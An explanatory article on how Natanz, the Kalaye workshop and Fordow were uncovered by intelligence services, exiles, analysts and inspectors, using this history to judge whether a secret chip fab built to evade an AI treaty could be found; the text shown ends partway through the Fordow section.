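# How secret nuclear sites were discovered (Natanz, Fordow, Al Kibar and North Korea's enrichment plants) and what this implies for finding a secret chip factory

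## What does a secret nuclear site have to hide, and what can give it away?

Since 2002 the world has learned of several secret nuclear plants. Iran hid two uranium enrichment plants, one at Natanz and one inside a mountain at Fordow. Syria built a reactor at Al Kibar, in its eastern desert. North Korea set up enrichment halls at Yongbyon and, it now appears, at Kangson near Pyongyang. Intelligence services, exiles and inspectors helped uncover these sites, and sometimes the country that built a plant announced it.

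People who study possible AI treaties have begun to look to this history for guidance. Training the largest AI systems takes thousands of specialised chips, so a treaty could work by tracking them. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concluded that with enough preparation, the main problems of verifying such a treaty would be no worse than those nuclear arms control had managed. A state that wanted to cheat might try to avoid the tracking by making chips in a secret semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab. The nuclear cases help in judging whether anyone would find that fab in time, because they show what gave earlier secret plants away and how late they were discovered.

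### Two materials and the plants that make them

A nuclear weapon needs a core that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, which in practice means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium is only 0.7 percent U-235, the isotope that splits readily, and nearly all the rest is U-238. Enrichment raises the U-235 share. Power plant fuel typically has 3 to 5 percent, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's page *Natanz Enrichment Complex*, while weapons typically need around 90 percent. Plutonium forms inside a reactor when U-238 absorbs neutrons. A chemical plant must then separate it from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing.

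The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body that inspects nuclear sites, estimates that a first bomb takes 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium. It calls either amount a "significant quantity".

Most uranium enrichment today uses centrifuges. A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas very fast inside a cylinder. The heavier U-238 molecules concentrate near the wall, leaving the gas nearer the middle slightly richer in U-235. One centrifuge achieves very little, so engineers pipe many of them together into a cascade, in which each stage passes its product to the next.

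*Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), a study by the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies, gives the example of a centrifuge plant that makes 250 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year. That is ten "significant quantities", each roughly enough for one bomb. Each kilogram takes about 200 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, so the plant must supply 50,000 units a year. A modest centrifuge supplies five, so the plant needs 10,000 of them. They fill roughly 10,000 square metres of floor and draw about 300 kilowatts, no more than many large commercial buildings. If the figures scale evenly, a plant for one bomb a year needs 1,000 centrifuges, 30 kilowatts and 1,000 square metres, the floor area of a modest supermarket.

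A reactor is much harder to hide. The Council estimated that a reactor making the same ten significant quantities a year, but of plutonium, would give off about 250 megawatts of heat, more than 800 times the electricity that the centrifuge plant uses. The operator has to release that heat into a river or the air, where infrared sensors on satellites can detect it. The Council called concealment "practically impossible for plutonium production" at about the time Syria was building its reactor at Al Kibar. One weakness of the heat argument is that a reactor gives off no heat until it runs, so infrared sensors can't reveal one that is still under construction.

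Both routes also need supporting plants. Producing one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium takes 4.4 to 7.2 tons of natural uranium, and producing one significant quantity of plutonium takes about 8 tons. This uranium must be mined, milled and chemically converted. Centrifuge builders need rotors made of high-strength aluminium, special steel or carbon fibre, along with precision bearings, vacuum pumps and frequency converters to control the motors. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs very pure graphite or heavy water. Few countries can produce all of this themselves.

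A state also has to hide the people who work on a secret programme. South Africa built six bombs in the 1980s with a secret workforce of about 1,000 people over the life of the programme and never more than 300 at once. Thousands more probably worked in uranium mining, conversion and enrichment, which were not secret. The Council thought that even an experienced state would need several hundred people.

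### What a state has to report

Nearly every country has promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, and has made an agreement that lets the IAEA check. These checks, known as safeguards, consist of reports from the state, measurements and inspections. The IAEA's model for these agreements, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), commits a state to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, so a hidden plant would break the agreement. But inspectors mostly went where the state had told them there was something to inspect, and the same rules let the IAEA ask only for the minimum information it needed.

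The weakness of this arrangement is the undeclared site, meaning a facility that a state had a duty to report and did not, or one that it built in secret outside any reporting system. North Korea, which announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, is an example of the second kind. Iraq first exposed the problem by running a secret weapons programme despite having a safeguards agreement. The IAEA cites the discovery of that programme, together with later events in North Korea, as the reason safeguards had to cover more than what states declared.

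The remedy was the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997. States join it voluntarily, but it binds them once in force. A state with a Protocol reports on its whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, and on the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. According to an IAEA factsheet, inspectors may enter any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or sometimes two hours' notice, and may take samples elsewhere. By the IAEA's count for 2024, 137 of the 182 states with a comprehensive safeguards agreement also had a Protocol. Neither Syria nor North Korea had one when it built its hidden plants. Iran signed one in December 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the Protocol provisionally until February 2006, and again from 2016 until February 2021.

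Code 3.1 of the Subsidiary Arrangements, a technical annex to the safeguards agreement, sets out when a state must report a new plant. The 1976 version set the deadline at 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive, so a state could legally spend years digging, building and installing machinery before reporting the plant. In the early 1990s the IAEA changed the rule to require earlier reporting. The current template, the IAEA's *Subsidiary Arrangement to the Agreement* (2017), requires preliminary design information as soon as the state decides to build, a completed questionnaire at least 180 days before construction begins, and another, on the plant as built, at least 180 days before nuclear material arrives. Under this modified rule, an unreported construction site is already a breach.

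Iran accepted the modified code in February 2003, after the exposure of Natanz, but announced in March 2007 that it was going back to the 1976 version because its parliament had never ratified the change. Acton (2009), in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility*, replied that parliament had not ratified the original arrangements either, and that Iran had since amended them several times without asking parliament. The IAEA objected that neither side can change the arrangements alone, and that the agreement contains no way to suspend them. The template supports both Acton and the IAEA, since it provides for amendment by an exchange of notes between the government and the IAEA and does not mention a parliament. Iran's legal case looks weak, but it was still useful in practice, because a state that keeps to the old rule can claim that it is not yet late in declaring an unfinished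 plant.

The dispute continues. Iran agreed to the modified code again in 2015, as South Asian Voices' *Iran's Tryst with the Modified Code 3.1* recounts, but stopped applying it on 23 February 2021. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran is the only state that has significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement but does not apply the code.

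### What a cotton swipe can show

Once inspectors are inside a building, they can use a test that is very hard to evade. They wipe surfaces with cotton cloths ten centimetres square and send the dust to a laboratory. *Environmental sample analysis*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that this works because every process leaks a little, however tight the seals. Samples taken around Iraq's bombed nuclear facilities after the 1991 Gulf War confirmed this.

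The IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria screens the swipes and removes identifying details, then shares the analysis with partner laboratories. According to the IAEA's *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear*, the method can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of nuclear material. Particle analysis examines single grains and can reveal how enriched the uranium is, whether it has been in a reactor, and how old it is. Bulk analysis is more sensitive, but it dissolves the whole sample and gives only an average. Neither method can show by itself how the material got there, because second-hand equipment carries dust from its previous owner.

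In 1999 an IAEA study group examined whether inspectors could find secret nuclear plants by sampling the air from a distance, and the National Research Council reported the results. The group considered a network of 26 sampling stations spread over a million square kilometres of the Middle East, and looked only at land close enough to roads, power lines and towns to support a secret plant. The network could detect reprocessing, which releases the radioactive gas krypton-85, over 85 percent of that land. For a centrifuge plant making one significant quantity a year, coverage fell to 2 percent. Even that figure assumed the plant leaked a gram of uranium a year, which was generous because the likely range went down to a hundredth of a gram. Swipe samples can therefore establish what a suspected enrichment plant has been doing, but inspectors need someone else to find the plant first.

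### How outsiders learn where to look

Satellite imagery covers the most ground. The IAEA acquired more than 2,800 commercial images in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Analysts can use images to date an excavation, measure a hall before the roof goes on, and spot fences, power lines and the burying of a building. But images are a poor guide to what a building is for. American analysts using satellite and aerial photographs correctly identified China's enrichment plant at Lanzhou two years before China's first nuclear test, which used uranium from that plant, but they underestimated its capacity and thought it was three years from operating. An ordinary-looking building is hard even to pick out, because analysts first need a cue, meaning information from another source, to know which of many thousands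 of roofs to examine.

Purchases often provide a lead. A procurement lead is an order or shipment of equipment or material that points to a hidden project, such as rotor-grade aluminium going to a company with no obvious use for it. It can expose a programme years before there is a building to photograph, and the quantities give a rough idea of the planned size. But goods pass through front companies and middlemen, and investigators may well be unable to trace them beyond a warehouse. Many of the items also have innocent uses.

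The largest known source of such leads was the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. Khan worked in the 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco and took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. Suppliers and middlemen on several continents later helped him sell the technology to other countries. Iran bought drawings and parts from the late 1980s. Libya ordered enough equipment for a plant of about 10,000 centrifuges and also received a bomb design. North Korea received about two dozen centrifuges, according to Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president. The United States and its partners diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya in October 2003, and Khan confessed on television the following February.

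A human source can reveal the purpose of a site, which photographs and invoices do not. The National Research Council considered human sources the surest way to detect hidden stocks of weapons, and expected them to be even more valuable for detecting production plants, where many more people know something. A single defector among hundreds of staff may be enough. The owner can guard against this by dividing up the work and lying to the workers, so an honest source may report only a fragment or a cover story. Sources can also make things up, and outsiders seldom have a quick way to tell.

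Exile groups pass on what contacts inside the country tell them, and unlike intelligence services they want publicity. The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an opposition group, publicly named Natanz in August 2002. Such a group can force a government to respond within weeks. But it also has a political cause and reasons to hide its sources, so its claims are hard to judge until somebody checks them at the site.

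Intercepted communications can link a person to a purchase and a place. The Council singled out messages between certain individuals as a way to decide which facilities to watch. Interception yields less against a small, disciplined project because its members communicate less. Governments rarely publish intercepts, so historians tend to underrate them.

Inspectors can enter a site, take measurements and swipe samples, and read shipping records, none of which a distant observer can do. But they mostly don't know where to look. Baker describes them as relying on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, plus their own limited information, to find undeclared sites. They also need the state to let them in. The Council expected the world to treat refusal of a well-founded request as an admission of guilt, but that is a political penalty and produces no evidence about what is inside.

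Finally, the owner may disclose the site out of pride, for bargaining power, or because it suspects that others already know. A disclosure can reveal very little. Iran told the IAEA on 12 June 2025 that it had an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and inspectors have not seen the plant since. Some diplomats believe it is in a tunnel complex there, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In November 2026, the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material.

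### Five dates and two measures

The "discovery" of any of these sites could refer to five different dates, and much of the argument over who failed to see what comes from mixing them up.

| Date | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Start of construction | Work begins on the site |
| First suspicion | An outside party first notices the site or has reason to look for it |
| Identification | An outside party knows with confidence what the site is for |
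| Public disclosure | The public learns that the site exists |
| First operation | The plant begins to run |

Two quantities follow from them. The detection delay is the time from the start of construction to identification. The warning margin is the time from identification to first operation, and it is negative if the plant was already running when outsiders worked out what it was:

detection delay = identification − start of construction

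warning margin = first operation − identification

The delay and the margin add up to the time the owner took to build the plant and start it up. If that takes five years and outsiders identify the plant after three, the delay is three years and the margin is two. If the plant starts up after two years, the same delay gives a margin of minus one, meaning outsiders identify it a year after it starts. Opponents of a slow builder therefore have more time to act before the plant starts up, even if they take just as long to find it.

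The dates when construction began and when a site was identified are seldom firm. A site may begin as a tunnel built for another purpose. Governments that identify a site have strong reasons to keep that secret, so public evidence often shows only the latest date by which they must have known. One country's intelligence service may also identify a site years before the IAEA does, so a date of identification is of little use unless we know who identified the site.

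## Who discovered the Natanz enrichment plant, and when?

Iranian exiles were the first to tell the public about Natanz, but the evidence suggests that American intelligence agencies already knew about it. Jeffrey Lewis, an American scholar of arms control, has long argued this. In Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), he wrote that the agencies watched Iran dig the site and told the IAEA about it before the exiles went public. The exiles still usually get the credit for the discovery. *Exiles and Iran Intel*, by Kerr, quotes President George W. Bush saying in March 2005 that Iran's secret facilities came to light "because a dissident group pointed it out to the world". The exiles' public disclosure did have consequences of its own.

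| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 or 2001 | Iran starts building at Natanz |
| Around December 2001 | American analysts have begun to suspect an enrichment plant |
| Around June 2002 | The United States gives the IAEA the site's coordinates |
| 14 August 2002 | An exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), names Natanz and Arak in public |
| September 2002 | The IAEA asks Iran about both sites |
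| 12 December 2002 | A Washington research group publishes satellite images and suggests that Natanz is an enrichment plant |
| 9 February 2003 | Iran's president acknowledges the plant |
| 21–22 February 2003 | The head of the IAEA visits |
| August 2003 | Inspectors take samples at a related workshop in Tehran |
| October 2003 | The pilot plant at Natanz starts up |
| February 2007 | The main plant starts up |

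### What American intelligence knew by the summer of 2002

The date construction began is uncertain. The exiles said in August 2002 that work had begun two years earlier, while Iran Watch's *Natanz*, a later profile of the site, gives 2001.

Lewis relies mainly on an article that Mark Hibbs published in the trade newsletter NuclearFuel on 23 December 2002. Western officials told Hibbs that American analysts had spent about a year "hardening suspicions" that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The analysts also suspected that a plant at Arak produced heavy water for reactors. They had high-resolution reconnaissance images and information about Iran's purchases, but Hibbs's sources did not say which came first. Lewis suspects that an informant inside the Khan network also helped.

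About six months before the article, so around June 2002, the United States gave the IAEA some of its findings, including the exact coordinates of both sites. The IAEA assigned a handful of staff in Vienna to investigate them using commercial satellite photographs.

Hibbs's officials were anonymous and had a reason to look well informed, because CNN had shown the images of Natanz eleven days earlier. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, is a more credible source. According to Arms Control Wonk, he confirmed the six-month figure to the Associated Press that same month. He did not support the American case against Iraq and had little to gain by making American intelligence look good.

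Other officials made similar claims later. In a March 2003 television interview, reported by the environmental group Bellona, Secretary of State Colin Powell credited "information that intelligence made available" for what the IAEA was finding in Iran. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, said in 2004 that it was "flat wrong" to think the exiles had surprised his agencies. Powell and Tenet were defending their own government, so their statements add only a little evidence. But an outside analyst whose institute had studied the site also told a conference that American and Israeli intelligence had known of some of Iran's secret sites long before August 2002, according to the Washington Institute's *The Iranian Nuclear Threat and U.S. Policy (Part I)* (2003).

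The record of an IAEA (2003) board meeting on 17 March seems to conflict with what ElBaradei told the Associated Press. At the meeting, he referred to information about Iran's fuel cycle that reached his staff in September 2002, a month after the exiles spoke. He may have meant the long-term plan, covering nuclear fuel as well as reactors, that Iran's vice-president announced at the IAEA's annual conference that month. Officials also have good reasons to leave an intelligence tip out of a formal record. The entry is too vague to outweigh ElBaradei's account to the Associated Press.

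Lewis goes slightly beyond his evidence when he writes that the United States briefed the IAEA on the purpose of Natanz as well as its location. The passage he quotes from Hibbs mentions only "a limited amount of crucial information" and the coordinates. Hibbs also wrote of suspicions, and the State Department was still calling Natanz a "suspect" enrichment plant in December 2002. The first suspicions therefore date from late 2001 or earlier. The plant had probably been identified by mid-2002, since a government would be unlikely to give the IAEA coordinates it did not trust, but nobody has published the assessment that would prove it.

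### What the exiles said, and who might have told them

The NCRI wants to overthrow the Iranian government and is closely tied to another exile organisation, the People's Mojahedin (MEK). Its spokesman, Alireza Jafarzadeh, spoke at the Willard Hotel in Washington on 14 August 2002. In *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects*, Jafarzadeh (2002) said that Iran was building a secret nuclear facility off the old road from Kashan to Natanz, 40 kilometres south-east of Kashan, and passing it off as a project to fight desertification. He said the buildings would be finished in three months and the equipment installed after that. He also named two construction companies and gave the Tehran address of a front company, Kala-Electric, that handled the project's business.

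He also said that the governor's office in Kashan was angry because the atomic energy organisation would tell it nothing about the site, and that guards had turned away a deputy governor of the province. If the story is true, Iran's secrecy had antagonised officials who knew roughly where the secret site was.

Jafarzadeh was right about the purpose of Arak. He called it a heavy water project, said that construction had begun in 1996, and explained that it stood on a river bank because it needed so much water. He was much vaguer about Natanz, and nobody listening would have learned that Iran was building an enrichment plant there. In the published text of his remarks, he calls it only a "nuclear facility". Lewis and Kerr both report that the NCRI described it as a site for "nuclear fuel production", and an analyst in the audience understood him to mean a factory for reactor fuel rods. Many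 countries have such factories, and they are of little use for making a bomb.

The State Department would not discuss the claims that day. Its spokesman said they involved intelligence matters, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group. We would expect this answer if the government already knew about the plant, but governments also give it when they know nothing.

Speaking for the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), Jafarzadeh attributed the findings to the group's research committee and to the People's Mojahedin's command inside Iran. The NCRI's *Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (2002) says that the two projects had stayed secret until the group's press conference, which is correct if it means secret from the public.

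Lewis thinks somebody leaked the American findings to the NCRI, which then muddled them. The timing fits, since the press conference came about two months after the IAEA received the coordinates. But he does not name a leaker or offer direct evidence.

Other writers suspect that the information came from Israel. The Christian Science Monitor reports a widespread belief that Israeli intelligence passed the evidence to the People's Mojahedin. Shahriar Ahy, an adviser to the Iranian monarchist Reza Pahlavi, told the journalist Connie Bruck that the details came from "a friendly government" and had gone to more than one opposition group. Bruck asked whether he meant Israel, and he smiled, according to Militarist Monitor's *The Vanishing Laptop Scoop*. Ahy belonged to a rival exile faction and had a reason to belittle the Mojahedin. Senior Israeli intelligence officials told Yossi Melman and Meir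 Javedanfar, who wrote a book on Iran's nuclear programme, that Israel had known about Natanz for a year before the press conference. They said Israel had kept quiet in public to protect its sources, according to Powerbase's wiki entry *Mujahideen-e Khalq*. But the officials were speaking in late 2006, when it was easy to claim foresight. Even if their claim is true, it doesn't show that Israel gave the information to the NCRI, and the only evidence that it did is Ahy's hint.

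Jafarzadeh's details help somewhat in choosing between these accounts. He named companies and described a provincial quarrel, which would be hard to learn from satellite images. He also said that a former prime minister had visited the site in early August, days before the press conference and well after the American briefing to the IAEA. If that was accurate, someone close to the project was still passing on information that month, which counts against the idea that the NCRI was only repeating a leaked American file. But that person could have been reporting either to the Mojahedin or to a foreign service that used them to make the information public.

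### How the analysts read the pictures

Corey Hinderstein was sitting in the front row at the Willard Hotel. She was a young analyst at the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a small Washington research group. She doubted that Jafarzadeh had found anything important, but she had never heard of Natanz and wanted to see it. In *The Deal Episode 1* (Lewis, 2020), she described what she did next.

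She began by writing down every town, road and distance that the exiles had mentioned. There was no Google Earth in 2002, so she went to the map room of the Library of Congress with a Farsi speaker. They found more than one place called Natanz. She then checked the candidates against a commercial catalogue of satellite photographs. The catalogue had no photographs of most of that desert, but it had three of the same patch, about 16 kilometres square. Companies did not photograph empty desert without a customer, so somebody else was already interested in the area.

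This fits Hibbs's report that IAEA staff were studying commercial photographs of the site, but it doesn't show who knew about it first. The picture ISIS bought dates from 16 September 2002, a month after the press conference, and Hinderstein does not date the others, so the exiles could have prompted the other customer as well as ISIS.

Hinderstein expected a fuel fabrication plant. Making fuel rods is dirty, industrial metalwork, and she knew what such a plant looked like from above because ISIS had spent a lot of time studying images of North Korea's. Natanz didn't look like one. The most obvious difference was a pair of enormous pits in which Iran was building two halls. *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2003) puts each hall at about 190 by 170 metres, or 32,000 square metres. Hinderstein remembered them as 50,000 square metres each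 in 2020, but the 2003 figure is safer because it was measured. A third structure between them, at 7,700 square metres, looked like a service building.

The depth of the halls also suggested an enrichment plant. A road ran down to them below ground level, and their walls were very thick, more than two metres according to American officials who spoke to reporters. The vehicle tunnel also seemed to have a shape that would keep a bomb from flying straight in. A country might bury an enrichment plant to protect it from air attack, but a factory for ordinary reactor fuel would hardly be worth the expense. In *Briefing by Spokesperson Richard Boucher on Developments in Iran’s Nuclear Program (Excerpts)* (Boucher, 2002), the State Department's spokesman read the commercial images the same way, pointing to perhaps three large underground structures, some already partly covered with earth.

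Above ground, a high-security enclosure held six large buildings with white roofs. The roofs had no exhausts, skylights or exits, and each pair of buildings had its own air-conditioning system. Sealed, cooled buildings are better suited to assembling delicate machines than to dirty metalwork.

Another clue was a word Jafarzadeh had used at one of the NCRI's press conferences, where he said that the plant contained "ladders" for making uranium fuel. Hinderstein knew of no nuclear equipment with that name, but then thought it might be a clumsy translation of a Persian term for centrifuge cascades. If she was right, the exiles had passed on an accurate detail without understanding it.

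ISIS (2002) published the images on 12 December, and CNN broadcast them. ISIS judged that Natanz was "unlikely" to be a fuel fabrication plant and "possibly" had an enrichment plant, in which case the buildings suggested centrifuges. It said that it had also drawn on "other sources", some of them confidential, so the photographs alone did not identify the plant. The analysts were more confident about Arak, where they recognised a heavy water plant under construction. They could not find a reactor that would use the heavy water, but five months later Iran told the IAEA that it intended to build one there.

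By the time Albright and Hinderstein published their fuller reading in March 2003, IAEA officials had been inside the site. What they wrote about the white-roofed buildings, which housed the assembly workshops and a pilot plant, owes a good deal to that visit. Their estimate of the plant's capacity was simple arithmetic. The two halls had about 60,000 square metres of floor, and a centrifuge takes up roughly one square metre, so allowing some space for other uses they could hold about 50,000 machines. At up to five separative work units each, the plant would supply

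50,000 × 5 = 250,000 separative work units a year.

Albright and Hinderstein estimated that 10,000 units a year, 4 percent of the total, would be enough for three bombs. But the plant's size also fitted Iran's civilian explanation. Iran said it wanted 6,000 megawatts of nuclear power, which would take about 600,000 units a year to fuel. The photographs could show that Natanz was a large enrichment plant, but not what Iran would do with it.

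The date of the photograph also mattered. In September 2002 the halls had no roof. By February 2003 a roof nearly covered the service building, and the road down to the halls was mostly underground. Someone who first looked a few years later would have had much less evidence.

### From the press conference to the visit

ElBaradei first raised Natanz with Iran in September 2002, at the IAEA's annual conference in Vienna. He asked Gholamreza Aghazadeh, Iran's vice-president and the head of its atomic energy organisation, whether Iran was building "a large underground nuclear related facility" there and a heavy water plant at Arak. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) says he was asking about media reports from the previous month. By then the IAEA had probably held the coordinates for about three months. The press reports let him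 ask without revealing what a member state had told him. Jafarzadeh's prepared remarks do not mention anything underground at Natanz, so the IAEA may have taken that detail from its own study of satellite photographs.

Aghazadeh agreed to a visit, first set for October, but Iran put it off. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran then asked to call off a trip planned for December, just before ISIS published its images. ISIS had shown its material to the IAEA beforehand, and Hinderstein recalls that IAEA officials "kind of begged" her group not to publish. They feared that Iran's leaders, once embarrassed, might expel the inspectors and build a bomb. President Mohammad Khatami acknowledged the enrichment plant in a televised speech on 9 February 2003, according to ISIS. ElBaradei arrived twelve days later with his head of safeguards.

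Iran declared two plants at Natanz to the IAEA for the first time during the visit. One was a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges, which was nearly complete. The other was the main plant in the buried halls, which Iran planned to fill with more than 50,000 centrifuges starting in early 2005. Iran's vice-president told ElBaradei that workers had already installed over 100 centrifuge casings in the pilot plant. Albright and Hinderstein describe a more advanced plant, with about 160 centrifuges running as a cascade, though without uranium, and parts on hand for another 1,000. An American official said the IAEA's visitors were "taken aback" by Iran's progress, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA ‘Taken Aback’ By Speed Of Iran’s Nuclear Program*. The visitors had expected a large site from the coordinates and photographs, but knew little about the machines inside.

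Iran also admitted that in 1991 it had imported 1,800 kilograms of natural uranium, in various chemical forms, without telling the IAEA. Satellite images could not have revealed this import. The supplier had only recently confirmed the sale, after repeated questions from the IAEA.

The buildings themselves were probably legal. Iran then followed the 1976 version of Code 3.1, which let it build first and report later, and it did not have to declare a heavy water plant at all. The breaches the IAEA listed in June 2003 mostly concerned the imported uranium and the places where Iran had stored or used it. The IAEA therefore could not simply have cited the rules and demanded to see Natanz in 2002.

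The exiles made a difference by putting the plant on the public record, with directions good enough for a determined analyst to follow, although they did not identify the plant and were not the first outsiders to know of it. ISIS said it found both sites using the NCRI's information. The images, the press coverage and the pressure on Iran all followed. ElBaradei might have asked about Natanz in September anyway, since his staff were already studying it. But Iran stalled for five months even under public scrutiny, and a private question would have been easier to dismiss.

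The NCRI had less success with its later claims. Inspectors followed one of them to an industrial complex at Kolahdouz, in western Tehran, took samples, and found no sign of nuclear material. In April 2005 an IAEA official told Kerr that none of the group's reports since Natanz had led to conclusive evidence.

The United States suspected the plant within about one or two years of the start of construction and probably identified it by June 2002. That was about 16 months before the pilot plant began running and more than four and a half years before the main plant did. Exposure lengthened the delay before the main plant ran, because Iran agreed in October 2003 to suspend enrichment for a time. Under the schedule it gave ElBaradei, Iran would have installed the first centrifuges in the main halls about two and a half years after the United States handed over the coordinates.

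### The workshop in Tehran

Iran told ElBaradei that it had developed its centrifuges without putting uranium in them, using computer models and tests with inert gas. IAEA experts doubted that anybody could build a plant like Natanz that way. If Iran had tested the centrifuges with uranium, it had done so somewhere else and had broken its safeguards agreement by not reporting the tests.

The most likely place was the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran, which Jafarzadeh had called Kala-Electric in August 2002 and described as a front. Reuters' *Days Before International Inspectors Are Expected to Visit Two Nuclear Sites* (2003) records another NCRI press conference on 20 February 2003, the day before ElBaradei saw Natanz. The press soon reported a claim by exiles that Iran was secretly testing centrifuges at a supposed watch factory. During the visit, IAEA officials asked about Kalaye, citing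 open sources. Christopher Ford wrote in a Hudson Institute paper that the request apparently rested on intelligence from member states. Both could be true, since inspectors can quote a public claim when their better information is secret, much as they had at Natanz.

Iran admitted that the workshop had made centrifuge parts but denied that uranium had ever been there. It refused a visit at first, arguing that it would have to give the IAEA such access only under an Additional Protocol, which it had not signed. It let inspectors into part of the workshop in March and all of it in May, but did not let them take samples until August. By then, the inspectors saw, the building had been substantially altered since their earlier visits.

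Despite the alterations, the August swipe samples contained particles of both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium, and the IAEA presented the results to Iran on 16 September. Samples from the pilot plant at Natanz had also contained highly enriched uranium. Iran blamed contaminated parts it had bought abroad, which meant giving up its claim to have developed the centrifuges on its own.

In October 2003 Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium gas at Kalaye. The gas came from the 1991 shipment, and Iran had earlier blamed leaking valves for the 1.9 kilograms missing from it. Iran's explanation that the highly enriched uranium particles came from foreign parts had more support. In 2005 the IAEA judged that its results tended to support a foreign origin for most of the particles, so the particles did not show that Iran had made weapon-grade uranium.

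## How was the Fordow plant found inside a mountain?

Once IAEA inspectors were visiting Natanz regularly, Iran could not make weapon-grade uranium there without the inspectors noticing. Western intelligence agencies assumed Iran would secretly build a second enrichment plant, and they looked for one. They found the plant, which Iran calls Fordow, in tunnels under a mountain about 20 kilometres north of the city of Qom. The site was on a base belonging to the Revolutionary Guards, an elite branch of Iran's armed forces.

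### A guarded tunnel

In 2006 the CIA noticed that Iran had moved an anti-aircraft battery to the mountain, according to TIME's *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure* (2009), which interviewed Leon Panetta, then the agency's director. Tunneling had already begun by June 2004. *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date* (Brannan, 2009) includes a commercial image from that month that shows two covered entrances and a heap of excavated earth. Images from the next two years show hardly any change. The investigative journalist Gareth Porter wrote in Common Dreams (2009) that American intelligence constantly watched many sites, including this one, because they had tunnels. The battery suggested that Iran had put something valuable in the tunnels at this site, or was about to.

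The purpose of the site was unclear. Iran had dug tunnels on military bases across the country, and this site had also been a military one. Western diplomats described it as a former missile site, while Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said it had been an ammunition dump. Intelligence agencies also suspected Iran of running secret laboratories and workshops, any of which might have been put in a tunnel. Roland Jacquard, a security consultant in Paris, told TIME that some analysts thought the site could be a decoy, meant to distract the West from the real work elsewhere.

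Satellites could show only Fordow's entrances, the excavated rock, the support buildings and whatever the Iranians carried in, because everything important was inside the mountain from the start. At Natanz, analysts had been able to measure two enormous halls before they were roofed.

### How the agencies learned what it was for

Panetta first heard about the site in January 2009, before he took over the CIA. He told TIME that the agency then spent months trying to get better information, partly by "conducting covert operations into that area". He would not say what the operations were. Jacquard said that the Americans had also got information by breaking into Iranian computers, but he was not an official and did not explain how he knew.

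Other officials told the New York Times and the Washington Post that the credit belonged to several human sources as well as satellite images, and one claimed "excellent access" to the site (both papers' reports appear in the USAF Counterproliferation Center's *CPC Outreach Journal*, 2009). According to the U.S. government's *Public Points for Qom Disclosure*, only the most senior people in Iran's atomic energy organisation knew about the plant. If so, any informant who understood the whole project must have been very well placed, although a builder or supplier could have reported pieces of it.

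The breakthrough came in the spring of 2009, when the agencies saw sensitive equipment going into the tunnels. They also understood the design in detail and expected the plant to hold about 3,000 centrifuges, though Iran had not installed any. That number must have come from people, documents or computers, because a photograph of the mountainside could not have shown it.

Officials disagree about how early they knew. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), a senior official said that "from the very beginning" the agencies had information pointing to a secret centrifuge plant and were only waiting for construction to progress. But a counterterrorism official told TIME that the agencies had considered several explanations and became highly confident only in 2009. The U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*,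 a paper of prepared answers, also dates that confidence to "earlier this year". Spring 2009 is the safer date for identification, because the briefing official was defending years of silence and had a reason to make the early evidence sound strong.

British and French intelligence had also been looking for a second plant, and they pooled their information with the Americans. Officials refused to say which of the three found it first. Israel's role is less clear. The American papers describe the information as belonging to the United States, Britain and France, and the New York Times reported that Israeli officials had been told about the complex years earlier. But Panetta said that Israeli intelligence also helped prepare the dossier on the site.

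The United States kept studying Fordow long after the plant's purpose was known. In 2009 the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), the Pentagon agency that specializes in deeply buried targets, assigned an officer to the site, and a colleague soon joined him. They spent more than 15 years examining the geology, discarded rock, building materials and ventilation shafts, according to a speech in DTRA's *Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Gen. Dan Caine credits members* (2025). American bombers aimed at those shafts when they attacked the plant in June 2025.

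### Why three governments kept quiet

About three years passed between first suspicion and public disclosure, and the governments were confident of what they had found for roughly the last six months of that period. At the White House briefing, a reporter asked why they had not disclosed the plant earlier, when it would have been easier to stop.

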